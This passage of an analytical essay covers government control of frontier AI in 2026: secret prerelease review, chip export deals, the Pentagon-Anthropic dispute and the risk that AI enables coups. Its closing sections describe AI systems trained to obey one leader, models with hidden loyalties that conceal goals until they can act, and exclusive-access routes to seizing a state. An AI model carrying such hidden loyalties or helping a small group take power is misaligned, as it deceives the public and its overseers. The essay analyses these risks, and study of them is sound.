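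On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI used milder wording, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but confirmed that the government had requested the limited launch. It said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

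No export order applied to GPT-5.6. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that none was needed because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is liberal and opposes the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the right, also concluded that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary preapproval system. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for a cautious launch, but Altman called the delay "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone.

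The lists of approved organisations may matter more than the delays. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls the selection "industrial policy without accountability", because no one has published the criteria. Smaller firms, researchers and charities are unlikely to have the contacts to negotiate a place. Allies had similar trouble. European officials said they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, and US officials had reportedly objected to a South Korean telecoms company's access to Mythos because of suspected ties to China.

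The Center for American Progress imagines a worse case, in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But if the process for granting access is unpublished, the party denied the model might never find out.

### A framework that few companies can read

The administration finished the review framework in early August, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials would discuss it with companies the next day. The companies at that meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Outsiders could not learn which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

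The White House chose to keep the framework secret. Trump's order classified the test and the threshold but not the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official replied that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, more than two months after it was completed, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

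A secret review framework favours large developers even if no official intends it to. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the text published. A company that has read the rules can plan a release date, hire the right testers and tell investors what to expect, while a start-up that hasn't seen them has to guess or pay lobbyists to find out.

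On 29 September Trump and leading executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing any problems.

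The accord is not a licensing system. It contains no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. That is hard to reconcile with his administration's decision in June to take a model away from its users within hours. The accord places no limits on the government, so it would not stop officials from doing the same again.

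### Selling permission to export chips

The Trump administration has openly asked for a share of revenue in exchange for letting companies sell chips to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company would need licences to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export limits. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for licences. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share.

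Critics doubt that this is legal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging fees for licence applications. A company that agrees to pay is unlikely to sue, just as Intel had little reason to challenge a deal it had accepted. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of some advanced chips, including the H200. The chips are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China, so the government could collect its share when they enter the country and avoid calling it an export tax.

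The payments also weaken the security argument for the controls. A chip that would help the Chinese military will help it just as much after Nvidia has paid 15 percent, and the government had no good reason to block a chip that wouldn't. A defender of the deal could answer that many chips fall between these cases, and that a charge discourages some sales and compensates the treasury for the remaining risk. But the charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. At 25 percent, the government collects $1 billion for every $4 billion of chips that officials allow into China.

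### China's registration system

China has required developers to register public AI services since August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The rules do not cover systems that companies or laboratories use only internally.

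A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination to content that undermines state power. Under the standard, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers should be acceptable. The authorities also publish a list of registered services, which had passed 300 names by the end of 2024.

In some respects a Chinese start-up therefore knows more about its government's requirements than an American one does. Officials can still delay an application, but published rules make it harder for them to help a favoured firm. Publishing China's rules does little to disperse power, however, because the rules also protect the ruling party from criticism and the courts are not independent enough to overrule the regulator on such a matter.

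As far as outsiders can tell, the American process concerns hacking rather than speech. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. Courts would probably strike down such a demand, but a company would have to be willing to lose weeks of sales to challenge it.

### The case for review before release

These problems don't mean that governments should leave releases to the companies. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. An attacker can break into a hospital or a power company through a single unrepaired flaw, so defenders have to find and fix them all. Giving defenders a head start can therefore make a large difference. If a model can find 600 serious flaws in common software, and the software's makers can repair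 20 a day, a 30-day head start is just enough time to fix them all. If everybody gets the model on the same day, attackers can use it to exploit most of those flaws before the repairs are ready.

Waiting for harm before acting is a poor alternative. A developer can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back stolen data or knowledge of a flaw. If it has published the model, it also cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. A developer also has a commercial reason to judge its own model safe, because rivals will take its customers if it delays release.

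The government knows things a company does not, such as which hospitals and power networks foreign hackers have already entered. It also answers to voters, at least in principle, for risks to people who never bought the model. Transformer makes this argument even though it criticises the improvised process, and it holds that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy such capabilities. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, from the blog thezvi, also concedes that defenders badly need a head start and that prior review could be right if the government did it well.

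Some secrecy is also justified, because attackers could learn from a public test of hacking ability which weaknesses worry the government most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy accepts this but notes that export officials have for decades published the encryption key length that triggers controls while keeping their assessment methods classified. The government could likewise name the abilities that bring an AI model under review without releasing the test questions.

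Still, delaying a model's release gives defenders a useful head start only until attackers get a comparable model, whether foreign or freely downloadable. The people who make and run vulnerable software also need access to the model during the delay. Restricting GPT-5.6 to 20 companies kept it from some attackers, but also from most defenders. And officials can review a model without secretly choosing its customers or bargaining over unrelated commitments while it is off the market.

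### Putting the rules into law

The main alternative, which several developers say they want, is for Congress to decide when the government may hold back a model. Anthropic, while objecting to the June shutdown, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in statute. OpenAI called for mandatory testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

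The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI review models and that the Commerce Department's export control bureau be able to restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. In an emergency, the government would have to send written evidence of broad, ongoing harm to four congressional committees within 48 hours. The emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Under these rules, Congress would have seen the evidence for the Fable shutdown by 14 June, and Anthropic could have appealed instead of negotiating in private. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the shutdown, which lasted 19 days.

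A statute also has to define which models it covers. A draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set the threshold at 10²⁶ basic calculations used in training. A developer can work out how much computing it will use before training starts, and an official cannot easily manipulate that figure to favour a friend. But it is a rough measure of danger, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing, and further training can add dangerous abilities with little extra computing. De Mooy, who proposes five questions for judging any review process, would use such a number only to decide which models to examine more closely.

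Members of Congress have introduced other bills, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both of which the Center for American Progress calls early attempts to address some of these issues. The Center wants any law to let courts review restrictions and perhaps let Congress overturn them. A licensing law might also face a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment's protection of free speech may cover parts of a model or what people make with it.

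In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

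Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The plan could favour large companies. If assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 40 percent at one with $50 million. Large companies can also lend experts to the government and help write its tests. The Decoder makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal, which could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market.

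Parts of Amodei's plan would help smaller companies. The waiting period would apply only to companies whose models are much stronger than earlier ones, including Anthropic, and smaller rivals could use the time to catch up. Congress could also exempt small developers whose models are far from the frontier. Who benefits would depend on the details, and companies would lobby over them. But the existing arrangement can already be accused of favouring the largest developers, since they have read rules that their smaller competitors have not. If the rules were in a public law, those competitors could at least see which clauses hurt them and try to change them.

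The more serious objection to Amodei's plan is that it would give the state more power over AI companies. Today the government has to rely on a strained reading of export law to take a model off the market, and a company might persuade a court to reject that reading. A statute that allowed officials to block training would remove that legal doubt. Their use of this power would also be harder to monitor, because customers notice within minutes when a model is withdrawn but may never hear of one that a company had to abandon before it was finished.

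## Contracts and alliances between governments and AI firms

Governments also use frontier AI, and they usually buy it from companies. A contract gives the company income and sometimes data that only the state holds, such as medical records or footage from street cameras. It can also protect the company, since officials who rely on a supplier have a reason to side with it in disputes over regulation or exports. In return, the government gets a capability it could not build alone and help from people who understand it.

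### Who depends on whom

Each side's power depends largely on what it would lose if the contract ended. A company with annual sales of $150 million might not survive losing a contract worth $100 million a year, but a company with sales of $20 billion would lose only half a percent of its sales. The government may have several bidders when it signs, but three years later its staff know only one system and its records are in that system's format. *AI's Political Impact* notes that high switching costs make a company's withdrawal a credible possibility even if nobody threatens it.

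Officials can also depend on a supplier's knowledge. An agency has to decide how much a model is worth and which tests it must pass. If only the seller's employees know enough to judge these things, the seller in effect helps write its own contract.

Companies also lobby governments. The number of firms lobbying on AI-related issues in the United States has risen, probably not as part of a general increase in lobbying, because lobbying on immigration stayed roughly level over the same years. World Bank staff also credit the industry with shifting European regulation towards innovation and competitiveness. Journalists led by the Centro Latinoamericano de Investigación Periodística documented nearly 3,000 lobbying actions across several economies between 2012 and 2025. These figures measure effort rather than influence, and a company may lobby hardest when it is losing. They probably also miss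 some of the influence of companies that supply governments, because their engineers talk to officials every week as part of their work.

### Police data and commercial software

The best measurements of what a firm gains from a state contract besides money come from China's facial-recognition industry. To train software that matches faces, a firm needs many images of the same people from different angles, and Chinese police have such images. In 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm can reuse such data, or an algorithm trained on it, in a commercial product such as software that tracks shoppers around a store.

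Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether firms do this. In their model, a firm's commercial output is a function F(d, p, s, n), where d is government data, p is private data, s is tools the firm can share between products, and n is the staff and equipment it keeps for commercial work. More government data raises commercial output directly, and may also raise s as the firm learns to manage large datasets. But serving the police can take engineers away from commercial work, which lowers n, so a contract could raise or lower commercial output.

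The economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them to nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted new products in the software registrations that Chinese firms must file, and trained a neural network on 13,000 hand-labelled examples to sort the products by customer. They could not see what data the police handed over, so they used cameras as a proxy, calling a contract data-rich if its area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median area and data-scarce if it had fewer.

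A comparison of firms with and without contracts might show only that the police choose strong firms. The economists therefore compared firms that had all won police contracts, before and after the first one:

| Extra products three years after the first police contract | Data-scarce contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government software | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

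The differences equal 20.2 percent of firms' earlier commercial output and 51.9 percent of their earlier government output. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts. The commercial result also held when the economists controlled for the contract's value and the area's wealth, and when they left out contracts from a firm's home province, where its political connections are probably strongest.

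However, the police did not award contracts at random, and the firms with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital. The number of products is a poor measure of their quality. The neural network identified the intended customer correctly only about 72 percent of the time.

Firms without contracts cannot get the same data. Beraja and colleagues warn that this could discourage new firms and slow the whole sector. In an earlier working paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) concluded that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth while distorting innovation and infringing civil liberties.

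### What the police got

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied the other side of the exchange by combining the contracts with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a world news database.

Local police in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. A booming local economy might have caused both, so the economists also looked at unrest linked to the weather. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Purchases rose even more after this weather-driven unrest, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

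Whether the technology reduced unrest is harder to tell, because the places with the most unrest buy the most of it. The economists therefore compared how strongly the same kind of weather raised unrest in different places. The weather's effect was a quarter smaller where past police purchases of AI were one standard deviation higher, and about half as large where police had bought more of both AI and cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

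AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce unrest in this way. This is evidence against the explanation that well-run places have both more technology and fewer protests. But the estimate for police AI is imprecise, and its simplest version meets only a loose standard of statistical significance. The data also cover only unrest reported in the news.

Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Facial recognition therefore seems to have replaced some of the people a government would otherwise need to watch its citizens.

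The firms benefited too. Within two years of a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products (an increase of 48.6 percent), about five of them commercial. Such firms were also roughly three times as likely to start exporting as firms whose first contract came from another public body in an area with similar unrest.

The police contracts' advantage over the others is less certain. It shrank from about 10 products to four when the economists adjusted for the size of the firm and the contract, and a difference that small could be due to chance. They argue that this adjusts for too much, since a large contract is one of the ways the police help a firm.

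The same contracts supported both commercial innovation and political control. Contracts that followed unrest helped commercial software at least as much as other police contracts did, so the political purpose had no visible economic cost. An industry ministry could accurately report new products and rising exports while the police used the technology to prevent protests.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation. Facial recognition is also unusual because the police own the best training data. Developers of frontier models rely much more on text and code from other sources, so government data probably helps them less. A government contract could still pay for their research and give officials a tool of control.

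### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the United States, Anthropic tried to limit what the government could do with its Claude models. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department was already using Claude under a policy that restricted some uses.

That September the department insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's account in a later court filing. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026) reports that the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human making the decision. The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's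 *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it would not accept the limits. The dispute was therefore mainly about who had the right to decide how Claude could be used.

On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier on security grounds. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) adds that they told all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

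The ban on contractors could do far more damage than the loss of the contract. If a company sells $200 million of services to the department and $2 billion to businesses that also work for the department, losing the contract costs it $200 million, but the ban threatens the other $2 billion. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note on the litigation, records that the government's lawyers later described the ban more narrowly, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department. By then, Anthropic's customers had already heard the broader description.

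The government argued that a supplier must not limit lawful military operations, and Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government. Voters and Congress can hold a president responsible for how the armed forces fight, but they cannot vote out a company's executives. A commander who plans around a model also needs to know that it will not refuse a task halfway through an operation.

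Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its views. It warned that the same could happen to any federal contractor whose opinions the government dislikes, Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. "Lawful" can also be a weak limit in practice, because the department's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and a court may never review their decision if the programme is secret.

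The government's argument is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason for the ban on unrelated business, because that ban would not have made any military system more reliable.

### Two courts and two laws

The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
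|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, against the government | 25 September 2026, for the government by 2–1 |
| Effect | Permanently blocks this designation and related agency actions | Lets the department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in the department's work |

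In California, Judge Rita Lin had already ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage in March. The government then submitted its written justification, which Lin called "slim". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found "unlawful retaliation". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising them. She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

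The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The judges compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

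In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld that designation. The law covers the risk that someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and they read "manipulate" broadly enough to include training a model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. They also found that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy.

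Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News reports that she did not consider a contractor a supply-chain risk under this law if it is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly. Her distinction is sensible because a saboteur hides a flaw in a product, whereas Anthropic told the department in advance what Claude would not do, and the department was free to buy something else.

The majority accepted that the department had skipped procedures the law requires before such a designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges treated this as harmless, and Anthropic's filing quotes them saying the missing steps would not have affected the decision. That reasoning greatly weakens the requirement, because an official who has already decided can nearly always say that a hearing would have changed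 nothing.

The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. They are harder to reconcile on motive, though they may differ there because the courts judged different acts. A contract dispute could explain the narrower order about the department's own work, while the ban on unrelated business looks more like punishment.

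After the September ruling, the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). Anthropic says the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That probably overstates the ruling's reach, because the department still has to show that no milder measure would work. Even so, a company thinking of refusing a government request now has to consider more than the loss of one contract.

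On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

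The government still needed Anthropic. In April, a month after the Pentagon labelled the company a risk, the White House was trying to protect its own access to Mythos.

### American chips in the Emirates

Governments also make deals with one another on behalf of their companies. According to *AI's Political Impact*, a major power wants other countries to use its AI because more customers lower the cost of each system and the supplier gains influence over technical standards. In 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the supply of AI technology. The United Arab Emirates has joined, along with other countries that tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade.

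The Emirates can offer money and energy, but they need American permission to buy the best chips. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus there. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it and run it with American partners. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth of them going to G42. As a first step, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in November 2025 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

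The deals gave American companies customers and foreign capital. They also placed a large amount of compute in a monarchy with few limits on its rulers. The US government can block further chip exports, but that threat weakens once American companies depend on the data centres they already have there.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42 and is the Emirates' national security adviser. In January 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that an investment company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. According to the newspaper, Eric Trump signed the agreement four days before his father's inauguration in January 2025, and $187 million of the first payment was to go to Trump family entities.

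World Liberty had a second link to Tahnoon. In May 2025, two weeks before the campus announcement, the company said MGX, an Emirati investment fund he also chairs, would use World Liberty's digital dollar to pay for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of such a currency can invest the dollars that back it. At 4 percent interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the holder kept the coins.

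World Liberty defended the sale of the stake and said Trump had no part in it. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, saying his children manage the trust that holds his assets.

The claim that the money bought access to chips is an inference. *The New York Times* investigated the chip agreement and the Binance payment in 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. The administration also had a policy reason to approve the chips, since it wanted Gulf states to build on American technology instead of Chinese. It approved the same number of chips for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on the day it approved G42's purchase. This is only weak evidence against favouritism, because the Trump Organization has property deals in Saudi Arabia too.

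In *State Capitalism in America*, Sandler warns that deals with individual firms are especially open to abuse because the president and cabinet can decide one company's fate. In the Emirati case, if the reported terms are right, Trump's family stood to receive money from a foreign official whose company needed his administration's approval. This was a conflict of interest even without proof of a bargain, because American officials who wanted to refuse the chips would have had to disappoint one of the family's business partners, whether or not Trump ever mentioned it to them.

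## How control of AI can become control of the state

A later government can usually undo a bad subsidy or a corrupt contract. But if rulers use AI to govern without the people who could have stopped them, a later government may never get the chance to reverse that.

The argument that state direction of AI could become control of the state has three premises. First, rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Second, AI systems that did these people's work would leave fewer of them to refuse. Third, a government that directs its AI industry is well placed to get such systems and keep them from everyone else. History supports the first premise. The rest of the argument is mostly theoretical, because no government has yet replaced most of its soldiers or officials with AI.

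### How refusal works as a check

Even dictators rely on others to stay in power, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. They need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy going. After Park Chung Hee had removed the main limits on his power, he still depended on people who could turn against him, as his intelligence chief eventually did.

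A ruler's illegal order is more likely to be carried out if it needs fewer people, because there are fewer chances for someone to refuse. Suppose an order needs 100 people, each of whom independently has a 3 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that it goes through is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If it needs only 10 such people, the chance is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent.

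People tend to refuse orders together or not at all, because their decisions are not independent. They hear the same briefings, fear the same punishments and watch what their colleagues do. Rulers also choose subordinates for their loyalty, as Mobutu did.

Suppose nine illegal orders in ten look routine to the people who carry them out, and each person refuses those 1 percent of the time. The tenth is flagrant, and each person refuses it 21 percent of the time. The average is still 3 percent, but the results change:

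| People needed | Order goes through if refusals are independent | Order goes through if refusals cluster | Flagrant orders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 33% | Almost never |
| 10 | 74% | 82% | 9% |

Clustering weakens the check on average, because a hundred people will often all accept an order that looks routine. But a large group still stops nearly every flagrant order, while a small one lets some through.

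The calculation also assumes that one refusal is enough. If the ruler can replace up to five people who refuse with others who will obey, an order that needs 100 people goes through 92 percent of the time, even if people refuse independently of one another. Governments can replace companies too. When the Pentagon cut its use of Claude over Anthropic's restrictions, OpenAI announced within hours that it would provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics noted that its agreement allowed broad military use.

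Officials' refusal to act can also harm the public, as when they block a lawful reform or overlook a friend's unpaid taxes. A state that depends on fewer officials may therefore serve people better. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives the example of the US tax authority, which audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, partly because its simple software can only handle simple returns. More capable AI could also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

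### When AI does the work

AI systems can refuse orders too, and developers already train models to turn down some requests. A military model that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But copies of one model tend to make the same decision. If 100 copies replace 100 people, and all of them refuse an illegal order together 3 percent of the time, the order goes through 97 percent of the time. The safeguard then depends less on the number of copies than on who trained the model and whose instructions it puts first. The Pentagon and Anthropic were already arguing about a version of this question in 2026.

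The closest evidence that AI can reduce a state's need for people comes from Chinese police departments that hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition. Those departments still needed officers to make arrests, so the evidence only partly supports the claim.

Bullock and colleagues consider what might follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or beats nine in ten skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. They borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to protect people and one strong enough to oppress them. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving private groups abilities that the state cannot govern or by giving officials far more power to watch and control citizens.

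The enforcement of minor laws is one example of how AI could increase a government's power. In 2022 Tesla had to recall a version of its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do. Police officers miss most such offences and can use their judgement about the ones they see. If AI monitored every camera, a government could punish every offence, or it could punish only its critics, since they would have broken as many small rules as everyone else.

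Bullock and colleagues conclude that if people can control AGI, a few people will end up making the decisions unless someone deliberately builds in ways to spread that control. They reason from how bureaucracies work, since there is no government with AGI to study.

### Three risk factors

A Forethought report examines whether a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and identifies three risk factors.

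One route is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. A leader has to earn a human subordinate's loyalty and can lose it, but a developer could train AI systems to obey one person. The leader need not be planning a coup, since presidents and chief executives have everyday reasons to want systems that follow their instructions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military hurriedly adopts robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict.

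An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the public while secretly favouring someone. Researchers have built demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, which gives the idea some experimental support. No government is known to have used a system with a hidden political loyalty, although a successful case would be hard to discover.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where one group can use an AI capability that everyone else is denied. A few officials or executives might then have better advice and technical help than anyone who might oppose them. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, because outside inspectors would have only weaker AI to help them.

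Loyal AI systems become dangerous mainly once armies and governments depend on them. Exclusive access to AI could become a problem sooner, because it can be dangerous without that dependence.

All of this is theoretical, since no such coup has happened. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that each risk factor depended on AI much more advanced than the systems of the time. AI has since advanced part of the way. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But a model that can hack cannot necessarily run an army or a ministry, and an army with few autonomous weapons still needs soldiers.

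### What state direction adds

A government that directs its AI industry already has some of the means to create these conditions. As a customer, it can demand a say in whose instructions a system follows. Through licences, it can get early access to a model, as it can under Executive Order 14409, or keep the model from other users. A developer will also find it harder to refuse requests from a government that supplies its chips or owns its shares.

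*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing laws appear adequate for governments to take control of AGI as a military technology, and that informal monitoring and steering would be even easier. Events in 2026 support the second claim, as the White House kept Mythos from more companies just by objecting. Roughly 50 companies already had the model, though, so the government's access was privileged but far from exclusive.

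The officials who direct the industry may have little power over the rest of the state. A science ministry that hands out GPUs does not command soldiers. A president may command them but still face hostile courts and legislators. The risk is greatest where the same few people control both the AI programme and the security forces, and appoint the people meant to oversee them.

### When a government no longer needs taxpayers

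Citizens also have power over a government because it needs their money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on their labour, taxes and military service. States had reason to build schools when they needed educated workers, and to extend political rights when they needed motivated soldiers.

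Oil revenue can make a state less dependent on taxing its people's work. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One explanation is that a government living on oil revenue gains little from making its people more productive. AI could have a similar effect if it replaced most paid work and a few AI companies became the state's main source of income. Schools would still benefit pupils, but the state would no longer recover the cost of schooling through taxes.

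Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year from people's wages and spending, and $10 billion from AI companies. A general strike that cut wages and spending in half for a year would cost the government 45 percent of its revenue. If it later collects $20 billion from wages and spending and $90 billion from AI companies, the same strike would cost it 9 percent.

Oil income does not determine how a government behaves. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and an autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. If AI surveillance made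 revolts easy to prevent, autocrats would lose that reason to share the money.

Norway is the more encouraging case. It saved its oil income in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, but it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found the oil. If a country waits until AI income arrives to build such institutions, its rulers may no longer have much reason to build them.

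The revenue argument is still a forecast when applied to AI. Taxes on companies made up only 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so most rich states still depend heavily on their people. The argument also requires AI to replace most workers, but AI may instead make many of them more productive. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, describes how AGI could concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, but calls this a tail risk (an unlikely but very bad outcome). Carvalho thinks AI might also create abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

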